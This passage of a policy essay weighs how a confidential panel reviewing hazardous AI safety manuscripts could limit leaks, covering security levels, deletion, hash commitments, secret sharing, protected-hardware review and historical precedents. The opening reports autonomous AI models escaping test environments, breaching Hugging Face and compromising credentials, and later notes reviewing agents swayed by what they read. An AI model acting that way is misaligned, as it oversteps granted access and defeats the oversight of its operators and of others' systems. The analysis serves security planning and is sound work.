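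OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face and exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the models took over roughly two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

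The models had attacked Hugging Face because of what they thought it stored. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A hazard panel's store might attract agents for the same reason, since manuscripts on AI safety could include unpublished test questions and answers. The panel would then have to worry about accidents at its member labs as well as criminals and spies.

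The panel might not get much warning of a leak. Before its models reached Hugging Face, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that they were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A panel with one part-time administrator would be unlikely to do better.

The incident can't be used to estimate a new value for p, because the main model was an internal prototype that ordinary criminals can't use, and Hugging Face runs a large public service with many more ways in than a small private store needs. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. But a small organisation is usually slower to repair its systems than a large one, so AI seems likely to hurt the panel more by making attacks easier than it helps by making defence easier. If p doubled from 3 to 6 percent, the five-year chance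 would rise from 14 to 27 percent.

### RAND's security levels and the panel's budget

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers. Level one should stop amateurs, and level two should stop professionals who attack whatever looks easy. Level three is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders. RAND assumes such an attack involves about ten people working for several months with up to $1 million. Level four is meant to withstand routine operations by leading state hackers, with about a hundred people working for a year and up to $10 million. Level five is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

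The reported involvement of Russian and Chinese spies at EMA suggests that a hazard panel should expect attackers of the fourth kind, but its budget is much more modest. Reviewing costs $360,000 a year in the running example. Watching the system day and night takes at least five full-time people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. At an assumed $200,000 each, that adds $1 million a year, nearly three times the cost of reviewing.

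Seven wealthy labs could easily pay this, at about $143,000 each, and the panel could hire an outside firm to do the work. Level three looks affordable if the labs are serious. A panel run by volunteers would probably reach only level one or two, like vendor-sec. Level four looks out of reach for a small organisation on its own, since it would need vetted staff, secure premises and constant testing by expert attackers. A government could provide these, but foreign members might then refuse to submit anything.

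RAND designed its scale for model weights, which are enormous files. A defender can limit how much data leaves and so make theft slow enough to notice. That works badly for manuscripts, which are much smaller. If each takes up 2 megabytes, all 300 take up 600 megabytes. A reviewer can also photograph a manuscript's important page with a phone. The leak from EMA's vaccine review caused trouble with only about 40 megabytes of data.

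### Labs are breached too

Supporters of a panel can reply that every manuscript already sits on a lab's computers, and that the July incident showed how vulnerable those are. The right measure is then the risk the panel adds. Suppose a manuscript has a 5 percent chance a year of leaking from its own lab, or 23 percent over five years. If a panel with an independent 3 percent annual risk also holds it, the five-year total rises to 34 percent, so the panel adds 11 points. The panel adds less risk when the lab's security is worse. If the lab's own risk is 20 percent a year, the panel raises the five-year total from 67 to 72 percent, or about five points.

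Publication also strengthens the reply somewhat. The panel would probably clear most papers, and a paper's text is no longer worth stealing once it is published. If the panel restricts one manuscript in five, about 60 of the 300 would still contain secrets after five years, plus any manuscripts under review at the time.

The same average loss can come from several small breaches or one large one. If each of the seven labs has a 3 percent chance of a breach every year, the chance that at least one is breached is 19 percent, and each breach exposes about 43 manuscripts. A panel with the same 3 percent risk would lose all 300 at once. The expected loss is nine manuscripts a year in both cases, but the single large loss seems worse because one thief would get the papers that look harmless individually but enable serious misuse when combined.

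The reply doesn't cover the reviewers' forms and emails, which would not exist without the panel. At EMA, the leaked file that drew *The BMJ*'s attention was an official's email about a vaccine's faults, which would not have been in the manufacturer's laboratory notebooks.

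## How much can the panel avoid seeing or keeping?

The panel can leave thieves less to find by asking for less material, showing it to fewer people and deleting it sooner. Each measure also takes away something reviewers may need. *Raziel* (2018), a paper on private computation, recounts a similar problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they know it, and by then they have it for free. Likewise, a hazard reviewer can't tell how dangerous a method is without learning at least part of it.

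### Summaries, redactions and split manuscripts

The panel could triage papers using a questionnaire or a one-page summary, and ask for the manuscript only if the response looks worrying. This protects the method from everyone outside the lab, including thieves and rival reviewers. If the panel can clear two-thirds of the 60 manuscripts a year from summaries, it receives 20 a year in full and holds 100 after five years instead of 300.

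But the panel then relies on authors to recognise the danger and admit it. The refusal paper would still get a full review, because one sentence is enough to show the hazard, but a routine-looking paper about making training more stable probably wouldn't. Wasil and colleagues warn that questionnaires can give a false sense of safety, since authors may treat them as a formality or rationalise a decision they have already made. The chair could discourage this by requesting the full text of a few cleared papers at random.

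Authors can redact a manuscript's most dangerous details before sending it. A rival reviewer who reads the refusal paper without the training examples and settings can still say whether the weakness is new, but not how easily someone could reproduce the method. One compromise is to give the full version to the two independent reviewers and the redacted one to the rival. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a forum post that proposes a shared hub for sensitive AI safety work, suggests permissions of this kind. It notes that a simple ladder of clearances wouldn't be enough, because a lab may want to keep a paper from one particular competitor's staff. The drawback is that the rival, who doesn't see the settings, may be the only one of the three who would know that they are standard practice.

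The chair could also split the manuscript, giving one reviewer the method, another the results and a third the risk statement, so that nobody has the whole paper. But each part would then have only one reader. If a reviewer recognises a danger 80 percent of the time, three who read everything and decide by majority vote will catch about 90 percent of dangerous papers, whereas one reviewer would catch a danger visible only in their part 80 percent of the time. All three could miss a danger that appears only when someone reads the method alongside the results. Splitting makes more sense for attachments, where a biologist can check a dataset without seeing the code.

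### Reading rooms and marked copies

If reviewers read the paper at the lab that wrote it, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, the panel needs no copy. A thief would have to break into the lab, and reviewers would take no files away, though they would remember what they read. They couldn't compare the manuscript side by side with another lab's papers, and the lab could watch what they looked up. If travel adds eight hours to each of the year's 180 reviews, it adds 1,440 hours to the 1,800 they already take. The arrangement suits independent reviewers much better than rivals, because a competitor's engineer might learn more from what they see and overhear at the lab than from the paper.

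Marking each reader's copy doesn't impair the reviewers' judgement. The panel gives each reader a version with slightly different wording and records who got which. Choosing between two suitable phrases in each of six places gives 64 versions (2⁶), enough for the 40 reviewers. If a long passage leaks word for word, the panel can look up whose copy it came from. The seven errors in Cistron's gene sequence accidentally served as marks of this kind.

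Marking each reviewer's copy deters people from leaking the text, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from using the idea. A chatbot can also remove most marks by rewording a page, which takes seconds. And because a mark only shows whose copy leaked, a reviewer would look guilty if a thief had used their password.

### Deleting manuscripts after three months

If the panel receives 60 manuscripts a year and keeps each for three months instead of five years, it holds about 15 at a time instead of 300. A $500,000 break-in would then cost a thief about $33,000 per manuscript, compared with about $11,600 at a single lab, so the panel would no longer be the better target. Deletion helps less against an undetected thief, like the intruder who read Mozilla's bug database for months. In a year, such a thief could still take about 75 manuscripts, the 15 already there and the 60 that arrived.

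The panel would also have to delete backups, email attachments and the copies on reviewers' laptops. The reviewers' forms need the same treatment.

By contrast, a U.S. federal policy of November 2026 requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to federally funded researchers to keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Old records can help investigators trace a suspicious customer. A hazard panel has a similar need, since HackerOne found its dishonest employee through access logs. But a log of who opened which file doesn't have to include the file, so the panel could keep the log for years and delete the manuscript.

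Appeals and audits are harder to reconcile with deletion, because someone has to read the paper again. The lab can resubmit its copy, but the panel would need to know that the lab hadn't changed it.

### Hash commitments

The panel can delete a manuscript and keep its hash, which lets it check later whether a file is the same text. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called a hash, often 64 characters long. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash. If the lab sends the file back a year later, the panel computes the hash again and compares.

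Authors can also use a hash to prove that they had a result first, without showing it to anyone:

1. They add a long random number to the end of the manuscript.
2. They compute the hash of the whole file and publish it somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or a public log.
3. They keep the file, including the random number, to themselves.
4. When they want credit, they release the file, and anyone can compute the hash and check that it matches.

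The random number stops people from guessing the committed sentence. Suppose a lab commits to "recipe B works" without one. A competitor who knows there are four recipes could hash all four possible sentences and see which one matches. If the lab adds a random number of 128 binary digits, the competitor has to try about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each sentence.

Wasil and colleagues mention an early version of this method. The 17th-century scientist Robert Hooke published the string *ceiiinosssttuv* before he was ready to announce his law of springs. It is an anagram of *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force". An anagram is less binding than a hash, because the same letters might spell a different sentence.

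A hash hides the text from everyone, including the panel, so the panel can't use it to judge how hazardous the work is. A team could also falsely claim priority by registering hashes of four contradictory claims and later revealing only the one that turned out to be true. A public log of every hash registered under the team's name would make this easy to spot.

### A repository that opens when someone else publishes

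Wasil and colleagues base a publication scheme on such time-stamps. Scientists who make a dual-use finding write it up, time-stamp the paper and put it in an encrypted private repository, with a short statement of why they held it back. If another team publishes the same or a sufficiently similar result, the original paper comes out with the statement. If nobody does so within a set time, the scientists may publish anyway. Ovadya and Whittlestone call a release that waits for an outside event "evented release". They also list reassessing the risk at intervals, such as every two months, as an alternative.

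The scheme is attractive because it gives researchers some credit for holding back. Wasil and colleagues concede that the credit would be partial, because citations and press coverage would probably be split between the two papers. They also worry that the scheme would slow the spread of useful safety findings and suggest letting authors argue for an exemption.

Judging whether two papers are similar looks like the harder problem. Suppose another team publishes a way to stop refusals by editing a model without retraining it. The attention hazard is mostly gone, because it is now public knowledge that refusals are fragile. But the training settings in the refusal paper are still secret, and releasing them would give attackers a second method. The refusal paper's authors have a reason to call the two papers similar, because they get credit when theirs comes out. Someone else should decide whether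 the papers are similar, and should release only as much detail as the other team has already made public.

A lab can prove it got a result first without a shared repository, by keeping its own papers and publishing only their hashes. Wasil and colleagues think a repository can store results with "only marginal risks of leaks", which seems optimistic given what happened to comparable collections.

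### Splitting the key

If the panel keeps some restricted manuscripts, it can encrypt them, but whoever holds the key becomes the target. *Secret sharing*, a method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, divides a key among several people. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can rebuild the key, but two holders together learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms 7 + 3x + 2x². It gives each of the five holders one value, calculated at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These values are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so any three holders can reconstruct it and find its value at x = 0, which is 7. Two holders can't, because their two points fit many curves with different values at x = 0. Real systems use much longer keys and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime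 number, so two holders can't rule out any key.

The five holders might be the chair, the auditor, two independent reviewers and an outside trustee. If each has a 5 percent chance a year of losing their piece to a thief, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets three or more is about 0.1 percent. With a single key holder it would be 5 percent. Two holders could also lose their pieces without locking the panel out. The calculation fails if all five use software with the same flaw. Secret sharing stops protecting a manuscript once three holders have unlocked it and a reviewer has it on screen. Reviewers can still judge a paper, but if every reading takes three people, few people will browse old manuscripts for connections.

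### What SecureDNA can check without seeing

Companies that make synthetic DNA use SecureDNA to screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms, and the people running the check never see the orders. The system has to hide both the orders, which may be trade secrets, and the list of hazards, which criminals could misuse. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on 67 million base pairs (letters of DNA) from providers in the United States, Europe and China.

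SecureDNA's curators scramble each sequence on the hazard list with a secret key, and the database contains only the scrambled versions. Several servers each hold a piece of the key, split by Shamir's method. When an order arrives, the DNA company's computer cuts it into short stretches, disguises each one with a random number and sends it to the servers, which each apply their piece of the key. The company's computer combines the replies and removes the disguise, which leaves the stretch scrambled as if by the full key. It then sends the scrambled stretch to the database to check for a match. The company learns whether its order contains a hazard but doesn't see the list, and neither the servers nor the database can read the order.

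A plain hash wouldn't be safe here because DNA is too easy to guess. A stretch of 30 letters has about 10¹⁸ possible forms, and a determined attacker with a copy of the database could try them all. If the hash also depends on a secret key, the attacker has to send each guess through the servers, which limit the number of queries.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found weaknesses in how parts of the system verify each other's identity and messages. SecureDNA fixed the main one in version 1.1.0. None of the weaknesses involved breaking the system's mathematics, which suggests that a panel should pay outsiders to test any such system before trusting it. SecureDNA's developers told the researchers that hiding the hazard list matters less than it might seem, because most known hazards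 are already public. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a panel's unpublished manuscripts. The researchers also had the impression that the developers cared most about hiding customers' orders, because they were worried about adoption. Labs might care just as much about hiding their manuscripts, so privacy could determine whether they submit any.

Still, matching DNA is far easier than judging a paper. Checking a stretch of letters against a list gives a definite answer, but the list contains only hazards that someone has already identified, and the panel's job is mostly to recognise new ones. Two papers can also describe the same method without sharing a sentence, in which case their hashes wouldn't match.

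Rewording is becoming a problem for DNA screening too. AI design tools can rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that some screening tools didn't reliably catch such sequences until developers patched them. The patched tools detected 97 percent on average. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) then tested four patched tools on short fragments. Two detected them reliably without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two, but Horvitz still urgently calls for alternative approaches. A hazard panel could use private matching for narrow tasks, such as checking whether a manuscript's dataset contains another lab's secret test questions.

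### Review by software in protected hardware

An AI system could judge papers instead of a person, running where nobody can see what it reads. Some processors have a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment*, whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor can also issue a signed statement identifying the program running there.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies this to Arrow's problem. An inventor and a buyer each send an AI agent into the sealed area, where the agents can examine the invention and negotiate. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the details and the payment together. If they don't, the buyer learns nothing about the invention.

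A hazard panel could adapt this. The member labs would agree on a reviewing program, probably an open-weight model with published instructions. Authors would check the processor's statement and encrypt the manuscript so that only this program could open it. The program would read the paper, give one of two answers, "clear" or "send to human reviewers", and erase its copy. Nobody outside the authors' lab would see a paper the program cleared.

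The hardware is one weakness. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), which describes the negotiation scheme, acknowledges that real sealed areas aren't perfectly secure. A program's running time, power use or pattern of memory access can reveal something about what it is reading, and everyone has to trust the manufacturer. The scheme therefore spreads the secret across hardware from several independent providers, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't get it.

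The program's judgement is another weakness. *NDAI Agreements* finds that the scheme tolerates a fair amount of error by the agents, partly because the buyer can cap what its agent may spend. The panel has no similar way to limit the damage if its program wrongly clears a dangerous paper. The AI agents that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI missed data and adopted the viewpoint of whatever they were reading, and no person could catch such mistakes in a sealed area. Authors might also write a manuscript in a way designed to get the program to clear it. The program therefore seems better suited to finding papers that need a human reader than to clearing the rest.

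### Need-to-know at Conjecture

Limiting who can read each paper is easier than using any of this cryptography. Conjecture based its internal policy for research that could speed up the development of powerful AI on a calculation about secrecy. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21 percent. Suppose each person on a hazard panel has a 99 percent chance of keeping a manuscript secret. The chance that nobody leaks it is 67 percent if all 40 reviewers can read it, and 96 percent if only three reviewers and the chair can.

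Conjecture classes each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and they may tell colleagues only that they are working on something secret. Private information can be shared with a group, such as the whole company or another organisation, and public information can be shared with anyone. Staff can ask for any new project to start as secret, and the person in charge of the policy needs a good reason to refuse. Everyone on the list must agree before a secret project becomes private.

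The policy applies mainly to whole projects because individual ideas are hard to track. Conjecture designed it to prevent accidents, not to stop spies, and admits that the access lists are a minor security risk. Conjecture also recognises that researchers do better work when they can ask many people for advice.

One coordinator has access to every secret and private project, so someone at the company can see how its projects fit together. The policy names three successors to the coordinator, in order.

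### Two harmless papers

A hazard panel needs such a person even more, to spot pairs of papers that are dangerous only in combination. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the *composition problem*. Suppose one lab submits a way to find the few training examples that change a model's behaviour most. Another submits a large safety-testing collection of requests that chatbots should refuse. Each looks useful and fairly safe, but together they might give a reader most of the refusal trick. Only someone who sees both papers will notice the danger, and nearly every measure that limits access makes it less likely that anyone will see both.

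If the chair draws two of the 12 independent reviewers at random for each paper, any two papers have about a 32 percent chance (1 − 45/66) of sharing at least one reviewer. Deleting manuscripts early makes comparison harder still. Five years of submissions contain 44,850 pairs, but a panel that keeps only the latest 15 manuscripts can compare each new paper only with those, which covers about 10 percent of the pairs.

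DNA screening has a similar problem. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* points out that a customer can split an order between companies so that none of them can assess the danger. SecureDNA counters this by checking very short stretches, since even a small piece of a dangerous sequence may be recognisable. A review panel usually couldn't recognise a dangerous idea from only part of it.

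The most direct answer is a small standing staff who read every paper, which would take each of them 600 hours a year. But their wide access would increase the risk from leaks. Suppose every reader has a 1 percent chance each year of leaking everything they have read. After five years, the 40 reviewers would have read about 22 papers each, and the expected number of papers leaked would be about nine a year. Three staff members who had read all 300 papers would add another nine, and a leak by any one of them could expose the entire collection.

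Recruitment may be difficult too. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* reports "zero enthusiastic takers" among about a dozen people approached to coordinate between people with different levels of access. It also doubts that it makes sense to pay highly trusted experts to do this instead of research. A panel with seven wealthy members could offer better terms, at $120,000 a year each for those 600 hours. But any of the labs would be strongly tempted to hire someone who has read every lab's unpublished work.

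The conflict between deletion and comparison is smaller than the 10 percent figure suggests, because most papers eventually become public. The panel can safely delete its copy of a published paper because the staff can read the public version. The conflict remains only for the 60 or so restricted papers among the 300. The labs could keep those papers while the panel kept the hashes and a short index entry for each, noting what the work makes possible and what an attacker would still need. If a new manuscript seemed to supply the missing piece, the staff could ask the lab for the old paper. The index would be valuable to a thief, so it would need a split key. It would also miss combinations that nobody had thought of when writing the entries.

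Software running in protected hardware could search the full texts instead, if the panel kept encrypted copies of the restricted papers. Checking 60 new manuscripts a year against 60 restricted papers takes 3,600 comparisons. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of them, the staff have a manageable 36 extra pairs to read each year. This seems a better use of the software than deciding whether a single paper is safe, because a person reads both papers in a flagged pair before anyone acts on the result.

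If the panel finds a dangerous pair and the first paper is already public, it can only restrict the second, even though the second team did nothing more dangerous than the first. If the first paper is itself restricted, the panel can't explain its verdict without revealing another lab's secret. Under Navaie's rules, a missing explanation is a reason to refuse the restriction. An appeal committee could read both papers and confirm that the panel had a reason for the restriction, but the second lab would still have to hold back its work without knowing why.

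## Why would a firm obey a panel with no legal power?

If the panel can only give advice, a lab asked to hold back a paper without knowing why can publish it anyway, and the panel can do little more than complain. Whether labs follow the advice then depends on what they lose by waiting and what happens to them if they refuse.

### What a lab gives up by waiting

Suppose the panel asks the lab behind the refusal paper to wait six months before publishing. The delay costs the lab an assumed $1 million in publicity and recruiting. There is also a 30 percent chance that another lab publishes the same trick in the meantime, which would cost the first lab a further $3 million in lost credit. On average, waiting costs the first lab $1.9 million.

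Suppose also that early publication by anyone leads to $20 million of damage from misuse, and that the lab bears 5 percent of this, or $1 million, through its own customers. Waiting prevents the damage unless another lab publishes, so on average it saves the lab $0.7 million and everyone else $13.3 million. The lab ends up $1.2 million worse off, so a manager who cared only about the company would publish.

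The loss from waiting depends heavily on what the other labs do. If they also agree to wait, and the chance of being beaten falls to 10 percent, waiting costs the lab $1.3 million and saves it $0.9 million, so the net loss shrinks to $0.4 million. Restraint is fairly cheap when everyone joins, but each lab that stays out, or seems likely to cheat, makes it more expensive for the rest (the defector problem).

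### The unilateralist's curse

Things can go wrong even if no lab is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them can take an important step alone. If each follows their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group.

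Suppose seven labs hold the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that all seven judge correctly is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is 52 percent. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else valued the item less. Likewise, the lab that publishes is probably the one that most underestimated the danger.

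The labs' errors are unlikely to be independent, because their researchers read the same papers and run similar safety tests. If all seven always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be only 10 percent. In an intermediate case, a flaw in a shared test might have a 5 percent chance of misleading every lab, with separate mistakes bringing each lab's total error rate to 10 percent. The chance that at least one publishes would then be about 35 percent.

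Shared errors also weaken the remedy of having the labs vote and all follow the majority. A majority would wrongly call the result safe about 0.3 percent of the time if the labs' errors were independent, but about 5 percent of the time with the shared flaw, because a vote can't correct a mistake they all make. This is another reason to include reviewers who don't rely on the labs' own tests.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone. For a lab, this could mean following the panel's verdict even when its own researchers disagree. But each lab shouldn't have a veto. If each of the seven labs had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper dangerous, at least one would block it 52 percent of the time.

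The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without permission, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This objection seems stronger for dissidents than for dangerous training methods, since a lab that withholds a paper by mistake can still publish it later. But it has some force when the paper would help people protect themselves.

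### Physicists and uranium

Nuclear physicists had this argument in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that splitting uranium nuclei (fission) could lead to a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and secrecy was wrong. In March their group found that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction would need. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi again, and he agreed to go along with the majority. He asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers, more or less as the principle of conformity would have required.

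Szilard's friends then proposed a wider pact. Authors would still send papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed. Eugene Wigner, an ally of Szilard's, told a British colleague that the Americans knew they could lose out if scientists elsewhere kept publishing.

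The pact also needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, who had already published their own discovery of the neutrons. Joliot refused in early April. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team thought bombs were many years away. They also didn't believe everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If competitors published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power.

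A news release had also led the French to think that Americans had already announced the same discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project, instead attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent before all the Americans had joined. In both versions, Joliot refused partly because the Americans seemed to be publishing already.

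On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. According to Weart, this prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

A second attempt succeeded in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee, part of the National Research Council, passed the papers around by mail, cleared the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

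Breit had no legal power either, but German troops were defeating France, and that changed many people's minds. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told him that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan. Breit also needed to persuade only a few editors, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of the *Physical Review*. A hazard panel can't rely on journals in the same way, because a lab can post a paper on its own website.

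Weart's account suggests that secrecy mattered. That spring, before Breit's committee existed, Fermi had reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned instead to a rare form of hydrogen and never obtained enough of it.

But voluntary secrecy also failed, in an early case of the composition problem that a hazard panel should recognise. Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make a new element, later named plutonium, that was suitable for bombs. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

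### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the late 1970s it became worried about how much university researchers were publishing about cryptography. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* recounts that the agency's director, Bobby Inman, asked for talks and warned that the NSA might otherwise seek new laws.

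A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer rejected compulsory review, partly because it expected more cooperation with a voluntary scheme. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the group's 1981 proposal, under which nobody had to take part or obey. Authors would send their papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency would explain any objection as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

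Accounts of how well this worked differ. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called it a failure and repeated another writer's description of it as "all but officially ignored". Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982. Landau gives 35 for the same year and says the total had passed 500 by the start of 1988, or roughly 80 a year over that period. Wallerstein had put the whole field's output at under 100 papers a year. The field grew afterwards, but Pierce's verdict still looks premature.

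The NSA's reviews were easier to comply with because the agency approved nearly every paper and asked for few changes. It had objected to two papers by 1982, and Wallerstein says both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. Landau reports that at least one researcher later withheld work at the agency's request.

Although the process was voluntary, the agency also had leverage. Legislation was a threat, the agency reviewed cryptographers' applications for National Science Foundation grants, and it was a customer of some of the companies whose papers it read.

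That leverage worked on Xerox in 1989, but not on everyone who had a copy of a paper by one of its scientists, Ralph Merkle, about fast and inexpensive encryption. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that, according to Xerox, the NSA had asked the company not to publish the paper, though the agency said it had no record of a review. A colleague who had reviewed the paper for Merkle gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites.

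In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) claimed that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. Xerox said that its decision had nothing to do with pressure from the agency. Gilmore added that he sold nothing to the NSA himself. He believed that wider use of encryption would make computers safer, so he fits the description of a well-meaning unilateralist almost exactly, and it is hard to say he was wrong. A hazard panel would face the same weakness, because a member lab may accept a restriction that one of its reviewers or employees rejects.

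The NSA worried most about a single "blockbuster" paper slipping through. A high rate of compliance gives only limited reassurance against that risk. If a hazard panel restricts 12 papers a year and labs obey each time with 95 percent probability, there is a 46 percent chance each year that at least one paper is published against the panel's advice.

Pierce also mentions earlier voluntary censorship in the United States, which had mixed results. A scheme for newspapers in the First World War largely failed because the information appeared in publications that hadn't joined. A 1954 scheme to stop businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad did no better. Compliance was generally good with a narrow code issued after 1941 that named the types of military information to withhold. The war probably helped, but a short list is also easier to follow than a general request to be careful.

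### The bird flu papers

In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. In December the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others make such viruses. Only selected scientists would get the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

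The NSABB's advice on the H5N1 studies wasn't binding, but both journals held back the papers. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the National Institutes of Health had funded both studies and agreed with the board. Publishing anyway would have meant going against the researchers' funder as well as the board.

A World Health Organization panel supported full publication in February 2012, and the researchers revised their papers. When the board met again on 29 and 30 March, it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

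NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both airborne and highly dangerous. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for new strains, and that withholding it might damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and doubted that the data would help existing surveillance much in the near term.

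The board had new evidence when it reversed its decision, including unpublished data on the virus's spread, though critics could still read the reversal as giving in to pressure. Kawaoka told Scientific American that he thought the board had come to understand the work's value for public health (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). A hazard panel should expect to change its mind sometimes, and it should question authors before its first verdict to reduce reversals caused by misunderstanding.

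The board also called for a practical way to share sensitive results with people who need them, which its original plan had depended on. A hazard panel that recommends restricted access should set up that access beforehand. Otherwise, authors may reasonably argue that their only real choices are to publish or stay silent.

The journals waited more than three months in response to non-binding advice. The board then reversed itself, so nobody learned whether the journals would have accepted lasting redactions.

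| System | Who reviewed | Leverage | Who complied | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission pact, 1939 | No committee; authors would delay their own papers | Appeals to colleagues | Leading American and British physicists, but not the French | Collapsed within weeks |
| Fission committee, from 1940 | Physicists, by mail | Journal editors and fear of Germany | American journals | Gave way to official wartime secrecy |
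| NSA review, from 1981 | NSA staff | Grants, contracts and the threat of new laws | Many cryptographers, but not all | Still running in 1989 |
| H5N1 advice, 2011–12 | Outside experts advising the government | A funder's support | Both journals, while the advice stood | The board reversed its advice |

### Disclosure deadlines

People who coordinate the repair of software flaws have stronger leverage, because they can threaten to publish. After a researcher reports a flaw to the company that makes the software, the coordinator sets a date for making it public, whether or not the company has fixed it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90. A company that misses the date has to explain to its customers why they are at risk.

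A coordinator can get firms to comply without legal power because it holds the information and is willing to release it. A hazard panel that wants the information kept secret can't credibly threaten to do the same. Publishing the refusal paper's training settings would cause the harm the panel was trying to prevent, so the authors would know it was bluffing.

The panel's main sanction is to criticise a lab publicly after the lab has published, when there is no longer a secret to protect. If the panel names the lab earlier, it alerts everyone that something dangerous is coming. The criticism therefore comes too late to stop that paper, though it may influence the lab's next decision.

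Deadlines could still help with the other companies whose chatbots have the weakness. The panel could give them 90 days to improve their defences before the public version appears. A fixed end date would also reassure the authors that the delay won't become permanent.

### Axon, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

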